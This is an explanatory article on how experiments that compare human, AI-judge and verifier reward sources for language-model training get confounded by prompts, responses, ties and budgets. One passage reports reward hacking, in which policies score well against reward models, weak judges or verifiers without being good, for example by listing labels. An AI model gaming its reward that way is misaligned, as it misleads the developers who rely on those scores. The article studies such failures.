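# Confounds in experiments that compare human, AI-judge and verifier reward sources

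## Three reward sources and what it means to compare them

Developers first pretrain a language model to continue text, then post-train it to answer questions, follow instructions and write working code. Much of post-training uses reward. The model writes outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Its reward can come from human labelers who compare outputs, from an AI judge (a language model prompted or trained to do the same job), or from a verifier (a program that checks an output against a reference answer, a test suite or a rule). The reward source is whichever of these decides what earns reward.

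Researchers compare reward sources by training one policy per source and seeing which policy turns out better. Each training condition is an arm of the experiment. Often the arms differ in more than the reward source. Judge labels cost much less than human labels, so the judge arm tends to get more of them. A verifier needs questions with checkable answers, so its arm may train on mathematics while the others train on chat. If the finished policies differ, these other differences may be part or all of the reason.

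### One prompt, from response to reward

Take a prompt that all three sources can handle: "Pens cost $2 for three. What do 18 pens cost? Explain it to a child." (The answer is $12.)

Reward training rarely starts from a raw pretrained model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, puts supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at the base of post-training. In SFT a person or a stronger model writes a good response $y$ to each prompt $x$, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ learns to imitate it by minimizing

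$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The loss falls as the policy assigns more probability to the example responses. After this step, the model can at least attempt the pens question. Suppose it writes two responses. Response A is curt and correct. Response B is warm and describes little packets of pens, but it contains a multiplication error and gives the answer as $14.

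A human labeler now reads both responses and picks one. A careful labeler picks A, but a hurried one may well pick B. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the one the labeler picked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the OpenAI pipeline that set the pattern for later work. The labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

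People cannot keep this up during the training that follows. In one run that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the policy trained for 10,400 steps on 512 outputs per step, or some 5.3 million outputs. So developers usually train a reward model $r_\phi$ on the human labels and let it do the scoring. The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a labeler prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean 50%; a lead of one point means about 73%. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss is

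$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_w = r_\phi(x,y_w), \quad s_l = r_\phi(x,y_l).$$

In the next step, the policy update, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to produce higher-scoring responses. A penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this step and no human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points out that the reward "actually comes from an AI preference model". Human preferences therefore reach the policy through an imperfect approximation. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers outside the models' training group, the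 models predicted those labelers' choices 69.6% of the time.

The approximation also gets worse as training continues, because the reward model learned from responses that an early policy generated, and the later policy generates different ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, call such a reward model "stale". Developers can collect new labels and train a new one, but that takes time and money.

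An AI judge can replace either the human labeler or the reward model in this pipeline. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, used it as the labeler. The judge received a prompt, two responses and a written principle as a multiple-choice question, and its answers trained a preference model, which then supplied the reward. Lee and colleagues also tried a "direct" variant, in which the judge rates every new output from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This variant has no separate reward model that could become outdated during training.

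A verifier normally works only in this second, live position. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of an open training recipe, keeps the RLHF objective and swaps the reward model for a checking function. For a word problem, the function extracts the final number and compares it with the reference: 10 points for a match, 0 otherwise. Response A gets 10. Response B gets 0, and its friendly packets of pens count for nothing. (Other verifiers in the same recipe check whether a response obeys a stated constraint.)

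DeepSeek's update rule normalizes such scores within a group of responses. The policy samples 16 responses to a question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 1 and twelve earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct responses score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The policy then shifts toward the correct responses. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

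So a typical "humans versus verifier" experiment compares a frozen model that has learned to approximate people's choices with a verifier that checks every output live. The two arms differ in more than whether a person or a program does the judging. An AI judge is easier to compare with either one, because it can be used through a reward model, like the human arm, or to score outputs live, like the verifier arm.

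### Skipping the reward model

Many comparisons avoid reinforcement learning altogether and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. Their starting point is that the policy with the best trade-off between reward and drift has a known form: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, and renormalize. Turn that relation around and the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

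$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad g_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big].$$

This loss replaces $r_\phi$ in the reward-model loss with $g_\theta$, the reward that the policy's own probabilities imply. The reference $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, usually the SFT model. Training makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

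Standard DPO makes human and judge labels easier to compare because both enter the loss in the same form, so the route from label to policy is the same in both arms. But nobody scores new outputs in standard DPO, and a judge can do that at scale while a team of labelers cannot. A DPO study that finds human and judge labels equal therefore doesn't show how well a judge would have done if it had scored new outputs during training.

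Whatever the training method, the last step is for an evaluator (people, a language model or a benchmark with known answers) to score the finished policies on prompts held back from training. Ouyang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate, which is how often labelers preferred its outputs to those of a fixed baseline. The evaluator and the reward source are separate roles, but the same model sometimes fills both.

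### Who decides, and how the score arrives

The reward source is easily confused with the machinery that delivers the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sorts rewards into trained reward models, rule-based rewards and AI-judge rewards. This is a sensible way to sort machinery, but a reward model can be trained on labels from any source. For example, DeepSeek-R1's developers used a reward model "to capture human preferences", but another language model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled the 66,000 pairs used to train it for helpfulness, judging each pair four times. By the definition used here, the reward source for helpfulness was an AI judge. Classifying the system as human feedback because it uses a reward model would lead to the wrong comparison.

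### What can differ between arms

Following the pens prompt through the pipeline gives a list of everything that two arms need to share if only the source is to vary:

- The prompts. In the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, verifiers scored mathematics, code and logic, while reward models scored general requests.
- The candidate responses. Labelers often see two samples from the policy. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead paired one response from the policy with one from a separate "teacher" model, because the resulting policies did better.
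- The labeler, meaning its ability and instructions as well as its species. Sharma and colleagues traced nearly all of the gain from AI feedback in their tests to a judge stronger than the model that had written the SFT data.
- The form and number of labels. A label may be a ranking, a 60/40 preference, a score out of ten or a plain right-or-wrong, and there may be thousands of them or hundreds of thousands.
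- The starting model. The Tulu 3 team called its ability "a confounding factor" and repeated their verifier training from a weaker one. It could reach the same reward on the training questions, but it had to drift further from where it began, and the stronger start usually did better on test questions.
- The length of training, along with the strength of the drift penalty and the choice of which saved version of the policy to report.
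- The evaluator, if different arms face different ones, or if a single evaluator resembles the reward source of one arm more than the other's.

A confound is a difference between arms, other than the reward source, that could explain the result. Suppose people label answers to arithmetic questions, an AI judge labels poems, and the policy trained on the human labels then scores higher on an arithmetic test. Its practice at arithmetic explains the higher score at least as well as anything about human judgment.

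The other items on the list change the policies themselves, but the evaluator can make two equally good policies score differently.

### Source effect and package effect

Some differences between arms belong in the comparison. AI judges are cheaper than human annotators, for example, and a developer with a fixed budget cares about everything the money buys, including the extra labels. A study needs to make clear whether it measures the effect of the reward source alone or the results each source gives for the same budget.

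The source effect is the change in outcome when only the reward source changes. The package effect is the change when a source comes with its usual cost, volume and data. Write $Q(s, c)$ for the quality of a policy trained with source $s$ under conditions $c$, where $c$ covers everything on the list above except who or what does the judging. Let $c_H$ be the conditions typical of human labeling and $c_J$ those typical of a judge. Moving from humans to a judge then gives

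$$\text{source effect} = Q(J, c_H) - Q(H, c_H), \qquad \text{package effect} = Q(J, c_J) - Q(H, c_H).$$

A hypothetical study illustrates how much the two can differ. A team has $10,000 for labels. A human label costs $1 and a judge label costs $0.05. The team trains three policies from the same starting model, and an independent panel of people measures how often each beats a fixed reference.

| Arm | Preference pairs | Labeling cost | Win rate |
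|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 10,000 | $10,000 | 60% |
| Judge labels on the same pairs | 10,000 | $500 | 55% |
| Judge labels on all the budget buys | 200,000 | $10,000 | 66% |

The source effect is −5 points, meaning that the judge's labels are worse than the same number of human labels. The package effect is +6 points because the judge's extra 190,000 pairs add 11 points. Both numbers are correct, but a team that reads only the package effect may wrongly conclude that the judge gives better preference labels than people do. If the team reads only the source effect, it may spend its $10,000 on human labels and end up with the weaker policy.

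The source effect is also specific to the conditions under which the team measured it. If the team also collected 200,000 human labels, the gap between people and the judge might shrink, grow or change sign, and finding out would cost $200,000. Comparisons with verifiers are more strictly limited, because they are possible only on prompts that a verifier can score. A person, a judge and a verifier can all score an answer to the pens question, but nobody has a verifier for a letter of condolence, so the source effect between people and verifiers is undefined there.

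Studies have tried to measure both quantities. Lee and colleagues used human labels in one arm and AI labels in the other for the same response pairs, which comes close to measuring a source effect. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) matched the arms by dollars spent, so it measured the effect of the whole package.

### Why developers need the source effect

Developers choose a reward source partly by cost and partly by how hard they think it will be to hack. A policy hacks a reward when it finds outputs that score well without being good. DeepSeek's engineers did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1 because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. For the same reason, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another Chinese model, justifies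 mixing all three kinds of scoring on the grounds that rules are precise but narrow, trained reward models are "more susceptible to reward hacking", and judges are more robust but noisier. DeepSeek's engineers later stopped using conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself judges those tasks, guided by written rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

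These claims about sources and scoring methods have more influence than the evidence for them warrants. GLM-5 gives its ranking without any measurements. DeepSeek reported hacking in its final stage, where reward models scored general requests and verifiers scored mathematics and code, so the prompts differed along with the scorer.

Policies can also exploit the favored alternatives, AI judges and verifiers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained against two AI judges, one that agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts and one that agreed on 92%. Under the weaker judge, reward rose steeply while the panel's scores rose much less and then leveled off. The stronger judge reduced the hacking but didn't eliminate it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points to policies that had to infer a general rule from labeled examples but often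 satisfied the verifier by just listing each example's label.

The two-judge result makes the GLM-5 ranking hard to interpret. If a judge's resistance to hacking depends this much on its accuracy, then the claim that "judges are more robust than reward models" may hold for a strong judge compared with a reward model trained on few labels, but not for a weak judge compared with one trained on many. Settling this would require experimental arms that differ only in the scorer.

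## Different prompts and different candidate responses

Preference pairs can differ in their prompts, their responses and their labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the probability of a given pair as a product of three distributions, which in slightly simplified form is

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \mu(x)\;\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\;p(c \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ the distribution of responses, and $p$ the probability that the labeler gives the label $c$. A clean swap of reward source changes only $p$. If $\mu$ also changes, the arms have a prompt mismatch, and if $\pi$ also changes, they have a response mismatch. Both mismatches are easy to introduce, because the easiest way to compare human labels with judge labels is to download one dataset of each, and the two datasets rarely have the same prompts or response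 writers.

### Prompt mismatch

Few requests have an answer that a program can check. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) turned to AI judges partly because they thought it extremely hard to write a rule-based program that scores open-ended questions. Their test has ten questions in each of eight categories, and only a few categories, mainly mathematics and coding, suit a verifier, unlike writing and roleplay. The verifier arm of an experiment therefore tends to contain mathematics and coding prompts, while the human arm contains conversation.

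To see what this does to a result, suppose that training on a type of task adds 10 points on that type, multiplied by its share of the training data, whatever the reward source. The source effect is then zero by construction. The human arm trains on 80% chat and 20% mathematics, and the verifier arm on the reverse. (Its 20% of chat would have to be requests with a checkable constraint, such as a word limit.)

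| Arm | Gain on mathematics | Gain on chat | Test with 80% mathematics | Test with 50% | Test with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Verifier | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

On the mathematics-heavy test, the human arm gains 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 points and the verifier arm gains 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. The verifier looks more than twice as good, but a chat-heavy test favors the human labels just as strongly. If $t$ is the share of mathematics in the test, the verifier arm leads by $6(2t-1)$ points, so the choice of test determines which arm scores higher.

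A test split evenly between mathematics and chat appears to fix this only because the example assumes that both types of training are equally productive. If chat training adds 5 points instead of 10, the human arm gains 2 points on mathematics and 4 on chat, while the verifier arm gains 8 and 1. The balanced test then shows average gains of 3.0 for the human arm and 4.5 for the verifier arm, even though the reward source still has no effect.

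Changing the prompts has shifted real scores by similar amounts. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model that initially solved 46% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They varied both the reward model and the prompts. The best policy reached 62% when the prompts were GSM8K's own training questions and 58% when they were 60,908 general prompts. None of these runs used a verifier. An experiment that trained its verifier arm on GSM8K questions and its human arm on general prompts would therefore credit the verifier with a gain that the prompts alone can produce.

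The effect of the prompts depends on the scorer, so it can't be measured once and subtracted from every comparison. The GSM8K questions were useful with the 70-billion-parameter reward models, but the smallest reward model, trained only on the general dataset, produced worse policies on any prompts other than its own.

The general dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored responses from many models to prompts from several older collections. Ivison and colleagues split it by prompt collection, which varies the prompts while keeping GPT-4 as the labeler. Two collections of about 10,000 pairs each, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, gave reasoning scores of 47.8 and 50.6. Two of about 20,000 pairs each, ShareGPT and Flan V2, gave safety scores of 87.5 and 91.3. Yet the averages over all 11 benchmarks differed by only 0.5 and 1.0 points, respectively. A broad average can therefore hide the effect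 of a prompt mismatch that changes one skill by three or four points.

### Response mismatch

Two arms can use the same prompts and still train on different responses. Under DPO, the policy learns from the responses as well as from which one was preferred. If people chose between two outputs of a weak model and a judge chose between two outputs of a strong one, the judge arm may get better examples even when both labelers are equally good.

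How much the labeler can matter also depends on which models the two responses come from. *DCRM* (2025) separates preference datasets in which both responses come from the same model from those in which they come from different models, such as UltraFeedback and Orca pairs. When one of two different models is much stronger, nearly any competent labeler will pick its response, and so will a rule that picks the bigger model without reading the responses. Human and AI-judge labels on such pairs will therefore look interchangeable. Two responses from the same model differ in subtler ways, so the labeler's quality can affect the labels more.

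Studies disagree about how much response quality matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) combines theory with experiments on several tasks and concludes that the quality of the preferred responses is the main driver of DPO results, while the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. That would make response mismatch a serious confound. But Ivison and colleagues found little difference when they split UltraFeedback into three sets of 10,000 prompts, with responses from its strongest, mid-ranked and weakest models. The trained policies averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. They inferred that GPT-4's choices mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses.

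The two findings may be compatible. Within each set, the preferred response was the highest-scoring one for its prompt, and the best of several attempts by weak models can be a good answer, so sorting responses by model sorts them only roughly by quality. An average over 11 benchmarks is also a coarse measure of the outcome, as the prompt splits showed. Neither experiment changed the labeler, so neither provides a correction for comparisons of reward sources, and it is safer to hold the responses fixed in those comparisons.

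*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) checks for the two mismatches one at a time. The paper introduces a way to generate synthetic preference data without exposing private records, and compares it with a baseline that trains on the private data directly. The new method used public prompts and its own response generator, so either could have explained its lead. The researchers first reran the new method on the baseline's prompts, then reran the baseline with responses from the new method's generator. The baseline improved, so the generator accounted for some of the original gap, but the new method stayed ahead.

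### Fourteen datasets and one 13B model

The best-known comparison of human and synthetic preference data controlled for neither prompts nor candidate responses. In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tulu 2 13B on each of 14 preference datasets (counting UltraFeedback twice, because it was scored in two ways) and tested each policy on the same 11 benchmarks. They concluded that synthetic data works best. The top policy, trained on UltraFeedback, averaged 61.0, up from 56.8 before DPO. The best policy trained on human labels, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, averaged 58.1.

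The comparison used the same starting model, algorithm and benchmarks throughout, unlike most earlier work, but its 14 datasets had little in common. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), three classes of Anthropic model wrote the HH-RLHF responses, while the Stanford Human Preferences data consists of Reddit posts ranked by upvotes. Five of the 14 datasets illustrate the range.

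| Dataset | Prompts | Who wrote the responses | What decided the label | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot | Three classes of Anthropic model | Human labelers | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Whatever users typed | Pairs of anonymous models | The same users | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| PRM800K | Mathematics problems | A language model | Whether the answer was correct | 6,949 | 56.9 |
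| SHP-2 | Reddit and Stack Exchange posts | People replying | Votes | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Several older collections | Models of varied strength | GPT-4, aspect by aspect | 60,908 | 61.0 |

Every column changes from row to row, so the differences in the last column can't be attributed to the labels. Ivison and colleagues credited some of the result to a feature unrelated to whether the labelers were human or AI. Datasets whose labelers scored qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately did better for their size than datasets with one overall verdict. This was true of both human-labeled HelpSteer and AI-labeled UltraFeedback.

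The grouping is also questionable. PRM800K counts as human data, and people did annotate the original dataset, but the researchers made pairs from it by taking problems that the model had both solved and failed at least once, then pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Labeling pairs by correctness in this way is close to using a verifier, by the definitions used here.

The two Chatbot Arena datasets also lower the human group's average. The six datasets classed as human average 55.9, which is 2.7 points below the 58.6 average of the six synthetic ones. Without the Arena data, the human average rises to 57.3, which closes about half the gap. The Arena policies lost the most on safety, falling from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1. Ivison and colleagues took this as a sign that Arena volunteers prefer more toxic answers, which may be right. But Arena users also write their own prompts, and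 in the UltraFeedback splits, prompts from ShareGPT, which are also ordinary users' chats, lowered safety to 87.5 even though GPT-4 did all the labeling. Prompts probably explain some of the Arena result, but much of the drop of 24 to 34 points is left for the labelers and the responses to explain.

Two rows come much closer to a fair test. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator of human feedback and needed human and simulated labels that they could set side by side. They sampled responses from a single SFT model on a single set of 10,000 instructions and collected both kinds of label there. In the notation above, they kept $\mu$ and $\pi$ and replaced $p$. Ivison and colleagues trained on both label sets:

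| Training labels | Pairs | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 47.8 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | 9,686 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | 19,465 | 49.1 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |

GPT-4's labels still come out ahead, but by 0.7 points instead of 2.7, and neither set moved the model far from where it began. The sets also differ in more than their labels. The GPT-4 set has twice as many pairs, so at least half of them have no human counterpart. The number of pairs alone can produce a difference of this size. When Ivison and colleagues cut the StackExchange dataset from 500,000 pairs to 60,908, its average fell by 1.1 points, with the source of the labels unchanged. The finding that synthetic data works best is therefore still a reasonable guide to choosing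 a dataset in 2024, but it doesn't establish which labeler is better.

Dubois and colleagues had already run a comparison on their own data and found the opposite. They trained a 7B model by reinforcement learning on each kind of label and had crowdworkers compare the outputs with those of OpenAI's Davinci003. The policy trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4 labels 50%, and the SFT model 44%. With 805 test instructions, a five-point gap is about two standard errors. The algorithm, starting model and evaluator all differ from those of the later study, and the same crowdworkers supplied the human labels and judged the policies, which may favor the policy trained on human labels. Still, when prompts and response writers match, the sign of the difference depends on the rest of the setup, as one would expect if the label source makes little difference on these instructions.

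*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) benchmarked five widely used DPO datasets and annotated them sample by sample to compare their contents. Later experimenters can use those annotations to match datasets on content before comparing them.

### Dropping the pairs a labeler cannot decide

Reward sources that start with the same prompts and responses can end up with different ones after data cleaning, for example when ties are removed. Labelers often call a tie. In MultiPref, a human-labeled dataset, 26.32% of the annotations are ties, and *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores them in both training and evaluation. Ivison and colleagues removed ties from the Arena data. Removing ties seems harmless because standard DPO doesn't use pairs without a winner.

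A labeler ties, or reports low confidence, mostly on the pairs it finds hard, so dropping those pairs can hide a difference in accuracy. For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs are easy and 400 are hard. People and a judge both label 95% of the easy pairs correctly, but on the hard ones people are right 70% of the time and the judge picks at random. Over the whole set, people score 85% and the judge 77%. The judge then labels each pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and conflicting answers count as ties. If it is consistent on the easy pairs, only its random picks conflict, and they do so half the time, so 200 hard pairs drop out. On the remaining 800, the judge scores 84% and people 89%. If the other 200 hard pairs are dropped for low confidence, both score 95%, which removes the original eight-point gap without any improvement in the judge.

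The double-query rule is common practice. Zheng and colleagues proposed it as a conservative remedy for position bias, the tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. When they tested judges on pairs of near-identical answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The rule is a sensible way to avoid false wins, but it turns a defect of the judge into a missing data point. A judge's tie also doesn't prove that the responses are equally good. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) includes 100 pairs designed to have a moderate gap in quality, and two human annotators independently picked the same better response in 91 of them. The paper treats a judge's tie on such pairs as "resolution loss", so deleting those ties removes the judge's errors from the data.

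Measured agreement between an AI judge and humans can depend heavily on which pairs of responses are compared. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for redrawing scientific figures as editable slides, compares an AI judge's scores with human choices. When people had a preference, the judge agreed with them 72.4% of the time. Agreement was about 50% when the judge's two scores were less than two points apart and 87.0% when they were more than ten points apart. A researcher can therefore report almost any figure in that range by choosing a cutoff for the score gap.

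Labelers also differ in which pairs they call ties, and those pairs drop out of the agreement rate. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) had six AI judges and a human panel compare the same 120 pairs of answers. The people tied on 23% of items, and the judges on 22% to 42%. When a judge and an annotator both picked a side, they agreed at a rate of 0.69 to 0.75. But that rate covers only 278 to 382 of the 600 human annotations, with a different subset for each judge and the fewest annotations for the judge that ties most.

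If each arm then trains only on the pairs its own labeler could decide, the prompts will again differ between arms. When Casu and colleagues asked each judge the same question twice, the three most consistent judges repeated their verdicts 98% or 99% of the time on mathematics and science questions, and 91% to 97% of the time on open-ended ones. Filtering for consistency therefore removes a larger share of open-ended questions than of mathematics questions.

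Verifiers also drop pairs because of ties. A program that checks final answers gives the same score to two correct responses or to two wrong ones. If both responses to the pens question give $12 and only one explains it in a way a child can follow, a person can easily choose between them, but the verifier can't. Comparing only the pairs a verifier can separate therefore discards the cases where human judgment adds something.

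Some selection happens before an experimenter sees the data. The makers of HelpSteer3, another human-labeled set, filtered out high-disagreement items before release, and *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) points out that nobody can now recover the unfiltered population. Screening the labelers has a similar effect. Dubois and colleagues hired 16 of 34 candidates based on their agreement with the researchers, and later removed one annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That annotator may well have been careless, but screening one arm's labelers by their agreement with the other arm's labeler makes the two sets of labels more similar.

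### Making the data match

The most direct remedy is to have every source label the same pairs. Lee and colleagues came close to this, as did Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, although they kept only pairs that both of their labelers could decide. To avoid that selection, the experimenter can forbid ties. Dubois and colleagues offered people four options, from "Response 1 is better" to "Response 2 is better" with a "slightly" version of each, and about 18% of the answers were of the "slightly" kind. Alternatively, a tie can stay in the training data as half a vote for each side. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two responses' implied rewards $g_\theta$, the DPO loss on a tied pair becomes

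$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is smallest at $\Delta = 0$. Training then pushes the policy toward treating the two responses as equally good, which is what the labeler said.

Relabeling the same response pairs limits how far the result generalizes, because it applies only to those prompts and to the models or people that wrote the responses. A judge that agrees with people on samples from a 7B model may not agree with them on samples from a much stronger model, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Fixed pairs also rule out scoring responses as the model generates them.

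If the comparison includes a verifier, the shared prompts have to be ones whose responses every source can score. Using only these prompts removes the prompt mismatch but limits the conclusion to checkable tasks, where human judgment adds the least.

Reweighting keeps more of the data. Each training example gets a weight equal to the target share of its task type divided by that type's share in the arm. An even mix in the human arm of the first example requires a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for mathematics and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for chat. Both arms then gain 5 points on each type, and they tie on every test. Reweighting reduces precision, though. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, 1,000 pairs with these weights carry about as much information as 640 unweighted pairs. Discarding chat pairs until the mix is even would leave 400.

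The weights correct only for recorded categories. If one arm's mathematics prompts are primary-school arithmetic and the other's are competition problems, giving "mathematics" the same share in both arms doesn't remove that difference. Weighting also can't make up for a type of prompt that one arm lacks altogether.

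## Unequal labeling budgets

Arms that share every prompt and candidate response can still differ in how many labels they receive. Equalizing their budgets can mean giving them the same number of labels, spending the same amount on labels for each arm, or giving them labels that carry the same total information about which responses are better.

Price connects the first two. At $c$ dollars per label, a budget of $B$ dollars buys $n = B/c$ labels.

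In the earlier example, $10,000 bought either 10,000 human labels or 200,000 judge labels. Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the judge 75%. If each arm gets 10,000 labels, the human labels should produce the better policy, but if each arm gets $10,000, the policy trained on judge labels should be clearly better. The two policies should be equally good with 14,400 judge labels and 10,000 human labels, as long as all the errors are random (the derivation comes below).

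Published results also differ between equal-count and equal-dollar comparisons. *RLTHF* (2025) proposes sending only selected pairs to people, but its baselines include an equal-count comparison of DPO trained on the same dataset with either human or GPT-4o labels. Human labels did better on both datasets, with win rates of 55.7% against 49.2% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% against 59.2% on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Banerjee and colleagues studied similar tasks with equal dollars, and human data did not do better at any budget the two sources shared.

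### What $1,000 buys

At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, a human example costs $1.30 and a synthetic helpfulness example $0.0102, so $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. (Synthetic summarization examples cost $0.0194.)

The team trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on helpfulness and on summarization. Each run used SFT on the preferred responses, then DPO on the pairs. The team tested budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for both sources, plus a $13,000 tier for human data only, enough for 10,000 examples. They ran each configuration twice with different random seeds.

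The human helpfulness data came from HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), and the human summarization data from TL;DR. For the synthetic data, an 8B model wrote the prompts and both responses, and a 32B judge picked the winner. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each policy's outputs with the preferred responses in a test set of 2,048 prompts.

On helpfulness, most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rate leveled off for Llama and Qwen, and for Olmo it fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Policies trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained models up to $1,000. At $13,000, they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

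On summarization, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, against 72% for its best synthetic run. Qwen scored 41% before training, fell to 20% after 230 human examples, and needed about 6,000 to recover its starting score. Mixtures that split $13,000 between the two sources mostly did worse than the better source alone.

The results also allow a comparison at nearly equal counts, because the $100 synthetic helpfulness arm had about 9,800 examples, almost as many as the $13,000 human arm. For Llama and Qwen, that human arm beat the best synthetic result at any budget, so it also won at this count. No synthetic arm received $13,000, however, so the results don't include a comparison at equal spending. That amount would have bought about 1.3 million synthetic examples, twelve times as many as the team generated. More of the same data probably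 wouldn't have helped, because the curves flattened early, but a developer with $13,000 could have paid for a better generator than an 8B model.

Matching the dollars left several other things uncontrolled:

- **Prompts and responses.** The synthetic examples had new prompts and new responses as well as new labels. On summarization, the responses may explain most of the gap. The test compares each policy with TL;DR's own preferred summaries, so a policy that imitated such summaries perfectly would win about half the time. The human-data policies for Llama and Qwen finished at 59% and 53%, not far above that.
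- **The test set.** The team modeled its synthetic helpfulness data on HH-RLHF, down to the distribution of lengths, and HH-RLHF also supplied the helpfulness test. HelpSteer3 had no such advantage. Resemblance to the test isn't decisive, however, since policies trained on HH-RLHF itself did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3. (An appendix lists HH-RLHF as an evaluation set only, but the results include policies trained on it.)
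- **The evaluator.** An AI model decided every win. On 50 helpfulness comparisons it agreed with two of the paper's authors 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time.
- **The human price.** The $1.30 comes from an Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful outputs. It divides a labor bill of at least $60,000 by the number of examples. It isn't what any of the four human datasets cost.

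Banerjee and colleagues tested the effect of the price of human labels by redrawing their curves with prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and their conclusions held. The conclusions were very unlikely to change over that range, because the two sources differ in price by a factor of 127. A budget of $1,000 would cover 10,000 human examples only if each cost no more than $0.10. The check also holds the win rates fixed, so it can't show whether better-paid labelers would have produced better labels.

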